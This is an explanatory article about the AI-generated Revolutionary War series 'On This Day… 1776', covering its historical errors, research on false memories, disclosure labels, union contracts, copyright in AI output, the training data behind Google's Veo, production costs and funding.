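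Old paintings pose another risk, because a model trained on pictures learns popular images as readily as accurate ones. The best-known picture of Knox's journey is Tom Lovell's painting of oxen dragging guns through snow. *Henry Knox's "Noble Train of Artillery": No Ox for Knox* (2019), in the Journal of the American Revolution, disputes the use of oxen. Knox told Washington that he had 80 yoke of oxen, but at the end of December he wrote in his journal that people had gone to the lake with nearly 124 pairs of horses. An artist who asks a video model for Knox's expedition will probably get something close to Lovell's painting.

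Few viewers in January 2026 can have mistaken the waxy faces for real footage. The risk of misleading viewers grows as the models improve, and it is greater for videos with less famous makers. 404 Media's *AI Generated Boring History Videos Are Flooding YouTube* quotes Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, as saying that someone can now make in a day what used to take six months. The series, with a few thousand views per episode, is a small source of bad history compared with the supply of anonymous videos.

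### What experiments have found about false memories

The experiment closest to this case used ordinary films. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Andrew Butler and colleagues had students read accurate texts about historical subjects and watch clips from feature films on the same subjects. Each clip contained some correct information and some that contradicted the text. A week later the students answered questions about the texts. The clips improved recall by about half when they agreed with the text, but when they contradicted it, students gave the film's version as much as 50% of the time.

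Among the students who were warned beforehand, a general statement that the film might contain errors helped much less than a specific one that identified the error. Viewers of "On This Day… 1776" get no list of the changes, and most won't have an accurate text beside them.

*Changing History*, a 2007 paper by Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus, tested how doctored photographs affect memory. The researchers showed 299 people in Italy photographs of protests in Beijing in 1989 and Rome in 2003. Some people saw altered versions, with a large crowd added in Beijing, and riot police and a masked demonstrator added in Rome. They remembered a bigger crowd in Beijing and more violence at the Rome march, which had been peaceful.

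*Synthetic Human Memories*, by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, tested the same idea with AI in 2024. The researchers showed 200 people a set of photographs, gave them an unrelated task, and then divided them into four groups of 50. The first group saw the original photographs again. The others saw AI-edited photographs, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited photographs. When the researchers asked what had been in the original photographs, the last group reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the first and was 1.19 times as confident in them.

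These results don't apply directly to the series. The MIT participants were trying to remember pictures they had seen a few minutes earlier, and the new versions interfered with those memories. Nobody remembers 1776, so the series can't distort memories of it, but it can teach people something false, as Butler's films did. The Italian study is somewhat more relevant because it concerned public events that people knew from the news, but its participants thought the photographs were real.

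There is also reason to doubt that AI pictures mislead people more than other media do. *Face/Off*, a 2023 experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, presented 436 people with nonexistent remakes of well-known films, such as "The Matrix" with Will Smith in the lead. On average, 49% falsely remembered a remake as real, but a short written description misled people as often as a deepfake clip. If that holds for history, the script's claim about Franklin matters more than the face that delivers it, and a cheap cartoon could mislead people just as easily.

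### The label on the videos

The Nightly reported that a small box reading "altered or synthetic content" appears in the top left-hand corner when an episode starts. A rule YouTube introduced in March 2024 requires uploaders to disclose AI-made or altered material that a viewer could mistake for a real person, place or event, including realistic scenes of events that never happened. Clearly unrealistic animation and the use of AI to help with a script are exempt. YouTube said at the time that it would put most labels in the video's description and use a more visible one on the player for sensitive subjects such as news and elections.

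The label is a small acknowledgment that the pictures are meant to look real, even though the studio calls the series animated. Under the same rule, the anime fight between Jefferson and King George probably wouldn't need a label, because it doesn't look real.

The label shows only that the pictures were made with AI, which the end credits also mention, naming Google DeepMind. Viewers can already see that a computer made Franklin's face, and the label doesn't help them judge whether he persuaded Paine to write. General warnings of this kind helped Butler's students least. A line in the description such as "Benjamin Rush, not Franklin, suggested the pamphlet" would probably help more and would be easy to add. The label also doesn't carry over when someone copies a clip to another site.

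Time's caption for the Betsy Ross episode adds to the confusion. It describes the series as "cinematic" short films but includes the hashtag "#HistoryDocumentary". Someone who finds the video by searching for documentaries could reasonably expect it to be factual.

### Documentary rules and "14th"

In September 2024 the Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find and license old material for documentaries, published guidelines on generative AI, though nobody can enforce them. The guidelines ask filmmakers to prefer primary sources, keep them in their original form where possible, tell the audience when AI has generated or changed what it sees, and keep an internal record of AI material. A few months earlier, viewers had questioned some photographs in "What Jennifer Did", a Netflix documentary about a real murder case. The Prindle Institute (2024) argued that such doubts threaten people's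 faith in documentaries even when the story and the interviews are true.

Ava DuVernay's documentary "14th" raises the same problem more sharply. The film, released in cinemas on 27 November 2026 and on Netflix on 4 December, is about the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. PBS News' *Ava DuVernay explores the history and meaning of the 14th Amendment* (2026) explains that the amendment made citizenship a birthright and protects the right to due process and equal treatment under the law. DuVernay used AI to animate photographs of Black Americans from the years after slavery. A reviewer quoted in Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026) describes the people in the animated photographs as blinking, laughing and fidgeting.

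DuVernay told The Hollywood Reporter that the team "didn't use it to fabricate a person", create an avatar or put words in anyone's mouth. The photographs were in the public domain, and viewers had said the movement brought them "closer to that time in history", which was the aim. The A.V. Club reported the same defence in *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026), but others at the publication were not persuaded. *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026) compared such images to sloppy Facebook feeds, and *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026) gave the film a C-minus.

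The first part of DuVernay's defence is true, because every person in those photographs lived, whereas Primordial Soup's Washington is entirely invented. But nobody knows whether the woman in a given photograph laughed after it was taken, or what her laugh was like, so the AI made that up. Token Runner says that the defence relies on an exception in the documentary guidelines for retouching, restoring and enlarging old images. Adding a laugh does none of these things. Public-domain status allows a filmmaker to use a picture but doesn't make the result accurate.

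"On This Day… 1776" contains far more invention than "14th", but "14th" is more likely to mislead because it animates photographs from the 1860s. Those photographs are historical evidence, which people expect to see in a documentary. Someone who sees an animated version first may not be able to tell afterwards which part the camera recorded. "On This Day… 1776" can't cause this confusion because there are no photographs from 1776. DuVernay could have reduced the risk by showing each original photograph before its animated version.

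## Did the AI take work from actors and crews, and who owns the result?

The series had no on-screen actors, sets, costumes or camera crew, and artists running video models did most of what animators would have done. Probably few actors lost jobs to it, since there is no sign that anyone planned to film the same scripts. Illustrators and animators have a stronger case that they lost work. Using models for that work also weakened the studio's copyright, because US law doesn't protect images generated from prompts alone.

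### Which jobs did the series keep?

| Work | Filmed historical drama | Conventional animation | "On This Day… 1776" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Writers | Writers | Writers |
| Faces and movement | Actors, extras, stunt performers | Animators | A video model, run by artists |
| Voices | The on-screen actors | Voice actors | Voice actors |
| Clothes and hair | Costume, hair and make-up crews | Character designers | Artists choosing references, then the model |
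| Places and objects | Set builders, props and location crews | Background artists and modellers | Artists choosing references, then the model |
| Camera and light | Camera and lighting crews | Layout and lighting artists | Artists designing shots, then the model |
| Music | Composer | Composer | Composer |
| Editing, sound, effects, colour | Post-production team | Post-production team | Post-production team |

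The series did without most of the people who would work on the set of a filmed drama. A cartoon would not have used on-screen actors either, so by that comparison the lost work belonged to animators and background artists. The studio calls the series animated, which supports comparing it with a cartoon, but its realistic faces make it look more like a filmed drama.

The series still used voice actors, but voicing a role takes less work than playing it on screen. An actor playing Washington on film would spend days in costume, but could probably record the dialogue for a five-minute episode in one session. Filming the soldiers on Prospect Hill would have given dozens of extras a day's work, but most of the soldiers in the AI-made scene required no performer.

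The team seems to have kept people in some of these jobs because AI did the work badly. The anonymous production source told Orland that the team's members had all experimented with AI writing, and "you know what kind of quality you get out of that". The source also said the AI voices on the temporary tracks were noticeably artificial and not ready for a professional production. These reasons may weaken as the models improve, and a producer who hires voice actors only because generated voices sound wrong would then have less reason to hire them.

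The source was more confident about editors and didn't think AI would ever replace them. "We actually desperately need an editor", the source said, meaning someone who notices that leaving a shot early would create urgency. That requires judging what an audience will feel, and it isn't obvious that a better video model could do this. But the source works with editors, and people in most trades find it easier to imagine AI doing another trade's job than their own.

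### Would the series have existed without AI?

If the series could only exist because AI made it cheap, it took no work from anyone. The source's remark that the team could never have achieved the same thing for the money supports this defence. The Mary Sue answered that the makers could have spent more on a conventional production. Perhaps they could have, but that doesn't show they would have. A magazine is unlikely to put a conventionally filmed costume drama with cannon, snow and crowds of soldiers on YouTube in five-minute pieces.

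Time also had fairly cheap alternatives to a costume drama, such as narrated drawings, a short cartoon, or a documentary built from paintings and surviving pamphlets. These would have employed illustrators, animators or researchers. According to Orland's source, the team had long been planning and researching how to tell this kind of story, so the idea may not have depended on the AI tools. Nobody involved has said what else they considered. The defence is convincing for camera crews and costume makers, but much less so for illustrators and animators.

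The series also created some jobs. In its advertisement for an AI artist, Primordial Soup says it prefers applicants from visual effects or filmmaking, so a few of the new jobs may have gone to people whose old ones were at risk. The studio hasn't published the size of its crew, so it's impossible to say whether the series created nearly as many jobs as were lost.

Critics who accept all this can still object to the precedent. A respected director who replaces on-screen actors makes it easier for the next producer to do so, even if no actor lost a part this time. Entertainment companies were interested. The Nightly reported early in 2026 that Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, was excited to "leverage new technical capabilities" and that Disney had made a deal with OpenAI.

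The technology has also spread to longer films. Orland's source said the team chose short videos partly because it is much harder to keep pictures consistent for two hours than for three minutes. Landymore (2026) reported in *The First Fully AI-Generated Movie to Receive an MPA Rating* that by October 2026 a fully AI-generated film, "Gods Don't Give Gifts", was heading for cinemas and seeking an Academy Award. The MPA is the trade body that rates films in the United States. There is no evidence that Aronofsky's series influenced the film's makers, who could have used the same tools without his example.

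Precedents matter in contract negotiations because, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, Hollywood studios dislike agreeing to terms for technology that isn't yet in established use. During the actors' negotiations in spring 2026, two studio sources still described synthetic performers as hypothetical, although "On This Day… 1776" had been online for months. The major studios evidently didn't regard the series as a precedent for their own work. Its bad reviews may also have discouraged imitators.

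Employment figures can't settle whether AI is taking work from actors and crews. The best-known is a January 2024 forecast by the consultancy CVL Economics, which surveyed 300 leaders of entertainment businesses and estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 US entertainment jobs over the following three years. Three-quarters of those surveyed said AI had already helped them cut, reduce or merge jobs. Both figures reflect executives' impressions and expectations rather than a count of people who lost work, and a "disrupted" job may still exist in another form. The groups that commissioned the study, including the Animation Guild, the union for Hollywood's animators, also had an interest in the result. Even a count of film jobs wouldn't isolate AI's effect, because the 2023 strikes, cuts in studio spending and the move of productions abroad all reduced US film work in the same years.

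### What do the actors' contracts allow?

SAG-AFTRA opposes replacing its members with generated characters. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* quotes the union's September 2025 statement saying so about Norwood, an AI "actress". The union does not appear to have commented publicly on "On This Day… 1776". Its contracts may explain why, because they leave a large gap for this kind of production.

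In ordinary language, the series' Washington is a synthetic performer, a computer-generated character who appears in place of a human actor. The 2023 film and television contract between the union and the studios used a narrower definition, under which the character also had to have no human voice. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a bulletin for members, states that a digital character with a live performer's voice "is not a 'synthetic performer'". Because Primordial Soup hired voice actors, its characters fell outside the definition.

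The 2023 rule was weak even where it applied. A producer who wanted a synthetic performer in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023). The rule exempted non-human characters, and if a producer broke it, the union could claim only money.

SAG-AFTRA members approved a stronger contract in June 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports a turnout of 19.25%. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Under it, producers commit not to put a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value in comparison with both a human actor and a digital replica, which is an AI copy of a real performer who has consent rights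 and is paid.

Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, gave TheWrap examples of reasons producers offer, such as a stunt that is too dangerous or physically impossible, or a character who is artificial in the story. Jefferson's boxing match with King George might qualify, but a man hauling up a flag would not, since any actor can do it. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award more in damages than an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, which would be a serious delay for a series that promised weekly episodes.

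The union had been expected to ask for something simpler, known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax". A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid the union what a human actor would have cost, so AI would have saved nothing on that role. The studios refused. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty also deters them, because a company can't know what an arbitrator will decide. That may deter a large studio with a release date to protect, but only if the union finds out and is willing to fight.

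The new contract's definition of a synthetic still leaves out characters voiced by people. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) defines a synthetic as a character with no natural person's voice, in a role for which the producer has hired no natural performer. In a production like this one, a character meets neither condition once an actor records a line for it.

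Animation has separate contracts, with different rules because the voice is the whole performance. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2024) summary for members, the 2023 versions defined "voice actor" as a human only. A producer who used a synthetic voice instead of an actor had to notify the union and bargain, even if the character was an animal. A copy of an actor's voice counted as a replica if business records linked it to that actor, whether or not listeners could recognise it. This change is sensible because voice actors often disguise their voices.

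Those contracts expired on 30 June 2026. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that members approved replacements on 29 October, with about 95% in favour, and that the terms apply from 1 July. According to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026), the new contracts keep the special rules for animation and add the AI protections from the 2026 live-action deal. Minimum pay rises by 3% a year for four years, which compounds to the 12.6% total that Ray gives.

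Together, the contracts treat three kinds of character roughly as follows:

| Character | Live-action contract since July 2026 | Animation contract |
|---|---|---|
| Generated face, human voice | Not a synthetic | Ordinary voice work |
| Generated face and voice | Notice, bargaining and proof of added value | Notice and bargaining over the voice |
| Copy of a real performer | Replica rules on consent and pay | Replica rules, even if the voice is unrecognisable |

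Several critics thought the series' Benjamin Franklin resembled Anthony Hopkins. The last row would matter if someone on the production had created that resemblance deliberately, because the union treats a character created to resemble a real performer as a digital replica. An accidental likeness is different, and there is no evidence that anyone asked a model to reproduce Hopkins's face.

Primordial Soup has said that the actors belong to the union, but not which agreement covered them. There presumably was one, because members aren't supposed to work for a producer without a union contract. The animation agreement is an obvious candidate. If it applied, it may have guaranteed the actors little money, because its 2023 terms set minimum rates for animated programmes on free, advertising-supported services only if they ran for at least 11 minutes and had a budget of at least $25,000 a minute.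 The early episodes are less than half the required length. The actors may have negotiated much better fees, or the studio may have used another of the union's contracts for online work.

The temporary AI voices are a less certain case. The 2023 animation terms required notice when a synthetic voice was used instead of a voice actor, but here actors recorded the final lines. SAG-AFTRA did object in 2025 when the game "Fortnite" gave Darth Vader an AI voice, complaining that the company behind it had replaced human work without notice or bargaining. Unlike the temporary tracks, which only people on the production heard, that voice was in the finished game.

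None of these contracts protects the animators, set builders or costume makers, because SAG-AFTRA doesn't represent them. Actors were the only group whose union had negotiated rules about generated characters, and they were also the group that still had a visible part in the series.

### Who owns an episode?

U.S. copyright protects original work by human authors. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, published a report on how that applies to AI. It concluded that AI output qualifies only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). It also found that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

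People can still own what they add. A person can claim authorship by modifying generated material in an expressive way, or by selecting and arranging it creatively, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Applied to the second episode, "Common Sense", the rules give a different answer for each part:

| Part of the episode | Does copyright protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Yes, except historical facts and Paine's own words | People wrote it |
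| Voices | Yes | Actors performed the lines |
| Score | Yes | Jordan Dykstra composed it |
| A shot generated from a written prompt | Probably not | The model determined most of what is visible |
| A shot that visibly follows a human drawing | In part | The drawing's own expression is still visible |
| Repairs by effects artists | Yes, if they are creative enough | People made the changes |
| The finished edit | Yes | People selected and arranged the shots |

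The Copyright Office ruled on a similar mix of human and AI work in 2023. Kristina Kashtanova wrote a comic book, "Zarya of the Dawn", and illustrated it with the image generator Midjourney. The Office protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images. If it treated an episode the same way, reposting all of "Common Sense" would infringe copyright in the script, performances, music and edit, but using six silent seconds of Franklin's face in another video might not infringe any copyright.

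The studio's best argument for owning the shots is the amount of planning behind them. Storyboards, references and shot designs involve far more human choice than typing a one-sentence prompt. Copyright also protects footage from a film set, even though the director doesn't control an actor's every movement.

But the team had little control over what each take would show, as Orland's source admitted, so the model determined a lot of what appears on screen. The Copyright Office's report compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over each one. In 2023 the Office refused to register Jason Allen's picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" without a disclaimer of its AI-generated parts, although Allen had entered prompts at least 624 times.

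In the best-known ruling since the report, Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human work is enough when people and a model both contribute. The Copyright Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the tools of early 2025. Newer models accept dozens of reference pictures and let an artist set the first and last frames of a shot, which gives the artist a stronger copyright claim than a text prompt does.

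Primordial Soup's surest way to own the images would have been to hire more artists, because the jobs it did without are largely the ones that would have given it full rights. In Google's "Dear Upstairs Neighbors", the model followed movement that animators had made first. Their work is visible in the result, so copyright can protect it. Filming an actor as Washington would have been easier still, because camera footage raises none of these doubts about copyright.

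It's also unclear which company holds the rights that do exist. Pearl's article on the studio includes a picture from the series credited "© Primordial Soup / Time / Google Deepmind / Salesforce", but this is a caption on a news site and probably just lists the names on the credits. The reported licence to Time Studios would make more sense if Primordial Soup owned the series, since Time Studios wouldn't need a licence for a series it already owned. The actors, writers and composer almost certainly signed their rights over to a producer, as is normal in film. US law allows this through "work made for hire", which makes the company that commissions a contribution to a film the legal author of that contribution if both sides agree in writing.

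The weak copyright matters little for a web series that few people watch, but it would matter more if the studio wanted to sell a long film or license its characters. The owner of a US work generally has to register it before suing over it, and the application has to identify any substantial AI-generated parts. Primordial Soup would then have to state publicly which pictures people had made.

### What was Veo trained on?

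The studio most likely used Google's Veo for some of the footage. Google has confirmed to CNBC that it uses YouTube videos to train Veo and Gemini, according to Net Influencer. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had already said in April 2024 that "some portion" of the site's videos might go into training models such as Gemini. Google hasn't published a list of the videos, so nobody outside the company can check whether a particular film or performance is among them.

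Dataconomy's *Google trains Veo AI on YouTube videos, creators object* (2025) describes a backlash from creators over copyright and consent. Many had uploaded their videos years before generative video existed and could hardly have expected to help build a competing tool. The Mary Sue made a related objection to "On This Day… 1776", noting that thousands of artists accuse such models of plagiarism.

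Google relies heavily on permission. Anyone who uploads a video to YouTube accepts terms that give Google a broad licence to use it, and the company has said that it uses uploads to improve its products, "including through machine learning and AI applications". This permission puts Google in a much stronger legal position than a company that collects videos without asking, but it is less convincing as a moral defence, because few people read the terms and a filmmaker who wants an audience can hardly avoid YouTube.

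The licence doesn't cover the clips people often upload from films they don't own, because they can't give Google rights that belong to someone else. In December 2025 Disney sent Google a letter accusing it of copying Disney's works on a massive scale to develop AI models, including Veo. Google responded that it trains on public data from the open web and gives rights holders ways to control their material. For works outside its licences, Google could argue fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that defence for language models trained on books, though one of them thought it would fail in many other cases.

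Three lawsuits that were before US courts in early 2026 show how much a company's position depends on how it got its material:

| Defendant | Who sued | Material | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Authors and visual artists | Text and pictures | Whether thousands of claims can go ahead together |
| Google | Independent musicians | Songs | Training of the music generator Lyria 3 |
| Runway | A YouTube creator | YouTube videos | Bypassing YouTube's protection against downloading |

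Google's licences could help it in the first case even before a court decides whether the training was legal. Members of a class action must have similar claims, but some of these authors and artists may have licensed their work to Google while others didn't. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee considered whether sorting them into classes was practical or even possible.

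The musicians, led by David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, sued Google on 6 March. They allege that it used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music without permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). Google has not specifically confirmed that it trained Lyria on YouTube uploads and declined to comment. This case has the least to do with the series, which has a human composer.

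The Runway case may be closer, because Primordial Soup lists Runway among the tools its artists should know. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) describes a 27 February complaint alleging that Runway used a downloading program to get around YouTube's technical protections. The same complaint would not work against Google's Veo, because Google owns YouTube and does not need to get around its protections.

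A ruling against one of these companies would not automatically make "On This Day… 1776" illegal. The company that trained the model would be the first target, while a filmmaker is at risk mainly if a finished shot closely resembles a protected work. Most of the series's subjects are safe, since nobody owns Washington's face or the text of "Common Sense", but modern pictures of the Revolution are riskier. Tom Lovell's twentieth-century painting of Knox's oxen may still be in copyright, and a model trained on copies of it could produce something too similar without the artist noticing.

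The actors have a stake in AI training too. Since July 2026, a producer under the live-action contract who sells performances to an outside company to train a public AI system has had to notify SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, discuss payment. The rule covers only paid licences, so uploading an episode to YouTube probably doesn't trigger it. Time has uploaded at least 14 episodes there, and Google's terms may let the company train future models on the human voices in them.

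## What did the series cost, who paid, and what did the studio gain?

Nobody involved has published a budget for "On This Day… 1776". The anonymous production source couldn't tell Orland how much the team was spending on generated video, but suggested that the method was much cheaper than filming a historical docudrama on location. The source gave no figures for either approach, so the comparison can't be checked from that account.

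The claim is still very likely true. Angel Studios' two-hour film "Young Washington" cost about $20 million, or roughly $167,000 a minute. At that rate, a four-minute episode would cost about $670,000, and the 14 known episodes more than $9 million. Nobody would spend that much on short YouTube videos, but even at a tenth of the rate, an episode would cost $67,000. Filming on location is also about the most expensive way to tell these stories, so almost any other method would look cheap by comparison. Narrated drawings might have cost less than the AI episodes.

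### What the footage cost

The cost of generating the footage is easier to estimate, assuming that Veo made all of it. In March 2026 Google listed Veo 3.1, then its latest video model, at $0.40 a second with sound. For a four-minute episode, the artists would generate 2,880 seconds of video at 12 takes a shot, costing $1,152, or 9,600 seconds at 40 takes, costing $3,840.

Google was still charging the same for the standard version in August, but by then it had cheaper options:

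| Model, with sound | Price per second | Episode at 12 takes a shot | Episode at 40 takes a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, March and August | $0.40 | $1,152 | $3,840 |
| Veo 3.1 in 4K, March and August | $0.60 | $1,728 | $5,760 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, March | $0.15 | $432 | $1,440 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast in 1080p, August | $0.12 | $346 | $1,152 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite in 1080p, August | $0.08 | $230 | $768 |
| Gemini Omni Flash in 720p, August | $0.10 | $288 | $960 |

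The team may not have needed the sound, because actors recorded the voices separately. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, charged $0.20 a second in August for Veo 3.1 without sound, half the usual price. Assuming 40 takes for every shot is also extreme, since the source mentioned a 40th take only as a possibility.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that each take is exactly as long as the shot in the finished episode. Google's *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model* lists fixed clip lengths of four, six and eight seconds, and many shots in the series are shorter than that. If a shot lasts three seconds on screen and every take runs for eight, twelve takes produce 96 seconds of video. A whole episode made this way would need 7,680 generated seconds and cost $3,072 at the standard price, or $10,240 with 40 takes per shot. Google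 Cloud doesn't charge for requests that fail, but it does charge for clips with visual errors, such as Washington's face changing shape.

Any experiments in the summer of 2025 would have cost nearly twice as much. The Decoder (2025) reported that Google cut the price of Veo 3 with sound from $0.75 to $0.40 per second that September. Reference pictures would add almost nothing to the cost, because an image from Google's Imagen 4 cost four cents in March, or $40 for a thousand.

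A few thousand dollars an episode is a reasonable guess for the footage. At $3,072 each, the 14 known episodes would cost about $43,000.

### Staff time and discounts

Labour probably cost more. At an assumed $50 an hour, one artist working full time for three weeks costs $6,000, and five people cost $30,000. The series needed writers, designers, voice actors, a composer, editors and sound mixers as well as the artists who ran the models.

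The source's "weeks" may overstate the paid time, since people can work on several episodes at once. Some overlap is likely, because the team released an episode about every ten days in the summer. The company behind the Nellie Bly film worked much faster, at about 12 hours for each finished minute. At that pace, a four-minute episode would take 48 hours and cost $2,400 in labour. That is more than the simple estimate of the software cost at 12 takes a shot, but less than the estimate at 40. The software could therefore cost more than the people, but only if a very small, quick team rejected nearly everything the model produced.

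The studio may not have paid the list price either. Under the 2025 partnership, Google DeepMind was to give Primordial Soup early access to its new tools, according to No Film School's *Darren Aronofsky Launched a Generative AI Storytelling Venture*. A company that lends out an unfinished tool may not charge for it. Google also offers its largest customers volume discounts. The launch announcement credits DeepMind's AI by name, possibly in exchange for a lower price, though neither company has described such an arrangement.

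If labour was the main expense, cheaper video generation would save the studio very little. A model that needed fewer takes would save much more, because an artist has to write a prompt for every failed take and watch the result.

### Who paid, and why?

Advertising can't have covered the cost. Even at an assumed rate of $10 per thousand views, which is generous, a summer episode with two thousand views would earn $20. Somebody had to pay in advance, and the only backer Primordial Soup named was Salesforce.

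The studio wrote only of Salesforce's "support", which could mean money, free software or both. Gizmodo called the company the sponsor in its launch-day article, *Darren Aronofsky’s New AI Series About the Revolutionary War Looks Like Dogshit*. Salesforce had an obvious commercial reason to take part. It says it helps organisations become "agentic enterprises" that combine people, AI agents and data, and a film crew spread around the world, working with AI and coordinating through Slack, is a good advertisement for that. The announcement explains what Slack did for the production. But much of the publicity was ridicule, and The A.V. Club put Salesforce in its mocking headline.

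Marc Benioff owns Time and co-founded Salesforce, which he has led for most of its history. Salesforce's sponsorship therefore helped to fill the YouTube channel of a magazine he owns. The launch announcement describes both companies at length without mentioning him, so a reader who didn't know he owned Time would take Salesforce for an unconnected sponsor. There is no evidence that Benioff proposed the series or approved the money. Salesforce's other shareholders have more reason than Time's readers to ask whether he did, because their company paid part of the bill and they don't own the magazine.

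Google wants well-known filmmakers to use its tools, and it has spent far more on this elsewhere. In June 2026 it agreed to invest $75 million in A24, the film company that released Aronofsky's "The Whale", as part of an AI research partnership. Dellinger (2026), in *Indie Darling A24 Takes $75 million From Google for 'AI Research'*, found the purpose unclear, since Google said the goals and creative milestones "will evolve over time". At Veo's standard price, $75 million would buy the footage for nearly 20,000 episodes at 40 takes a shot, so giving Primordial Soup free use of the model would have been very cheap publicity by comparison.

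Google can also learn more from a partner than from an ordinary customer. It tells paying customers of its models that it doesn't use their content to improve its products, but it set up the 2025 partnership partly to help it develop new tools. The bad reviews were some risk to Google because the credits name DeepMind. The reviews evidently didn't deter A24, which took the investment five months after the launch.

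Time Studios was looking for a role as a distributor. Its president, Ben Bitonti, said the series showed the company "evolving as a distribution home for visionary creators". Time could release a year of programmes without hiring a crew, and it already had the channel, so its financial risk was probably small unless it paid heavily for the licence. In return it offered reach. The announcement promised "massive audiences" and put Time's own at more than 120 million people worldwide. Time lent the series its name, but by the summer known episodes were drawing only one or two thousand views.

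### Raising money after the reviews

In a mid-July 2026 filing, Primordial Soup told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it was seeking $15 million from investors. It had already sold slightly more than $11 million in equity, according to Gonzalez. The filing lists Aronofsky and his producing partner, Dylan Golden, as executive officers.

The document is a Form D, a short notice that companies file when they sell shares privately. Companies don't have to disclose their investors, valuation or profits on it. They are supposed to file it within 15 days of the first sale, so the first investors probably committed around the start of July, five months after the reviews came out.

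The studio could still raise money despite the reviews. But the sale doesn't show that the series made money, or that the investors liked it or even considered it. They bought a share of the company's future business. Some may be friends of the founders, or companies that want a connection with Aronofsky, and better reviews might have brought in more money on better terms. The offer was still open, so the unsold $4 million doesn't show that investors were reluctant.

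Pearl thinks investors are paying for Aronofsky himself. His film for the Sphere, a Las Vegas venue with an enormous wraparound screen, took $44.5 million in one quarter, more than U2's concerts there. The film's success is a good explanation for the interest in him but a weak reason to expect profits from AI video. People travelled to the Sphere and bought expensive tickets for something they couldn't see at home, whereas "On This Day… 1776" was free and most of Time's subscribers ignored it.

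The studio says it plans to make branded content, films or videos that a company pays for to promote itself, usually less directly than in an ordinary advertisement. "On This Day… 1776" was already fairly close to that, since it had a sponsor whose product appears in the announcement. Branded content would suit the studio financially because a client pays whether or not the public watches. It would also test weak points of the technology such as spelling. Time published the series with "America" misspelled on a pamphlet, but a client is unlikely to accept a similar mistake in its own name.

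For now, Hollywood may be keener on AI than its audience is. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) reported in November that younger people had embraced AI for their own use, but that there was still a lot of opposition to it in entertainment and media. No new film or series from Primordial Soup has appeared in the press since the July filing, so it isn't clear what the investors' money is paying for. Pearl describes the company as hiring, which would be a normal first use of the money.

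Besides money, the studio gained practice by making at least 14 episodes in a little over six months, with a sponsor's help and too few viewers for later mistakes to do much harm. That experience may be worth more to the studio than the episodes, although the series considerably damaged Aronofsky's reputation.

### Why did "Young Washington" do better?

"Young Washington", a film about Washington's early military career in the 1750s, opened in American cinemas on 3 July 2026, during the same anniversary. It took an estimated $20.8 million from 2,700 cinemas in its opening weekend and placed third, according to Faith Talk 590's *‘Young Washington’ Shocks Hollywood with Top 3 Finish*. The distributor, Angel, announced in *America Has a New Favorite* (2026) that this was its biggest opening for a live-action film. The total of about $47 million made it roughly a modest hit, because cinemas usually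 keep around half and the distributor's share would barely cover the $20 million budget and some of the marketing.

Even that figure needs some caution. TheWrap's *‘Young Washington’ Review* objects that Angel uses the closing credits to ask viewers to buy extra tickets for other people, who may never use them. Some of the money therefore came from enthusiastic viewers who had already seen the film.

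*George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (Tan, 2026) reported a controversy over the film's use of AI a week before its release, so Pearl's remark that the effects got little attention is too strong. The complaints were milder than those about Aronofsky's series, though, and enough people still bought tickets.

The most likely reason is what the AI was used for. The film's director, Jon Erwin, said in a Variety interview reprinted by Hiru News that he employed five AI artists, who worked on about 100 shots. If the film runs two hours and its shots average five seconds, it has about 1,440 shots, and AI was used in roughly 7% of them. In "On This Day… 1776", AI generated the pictures in every shot.

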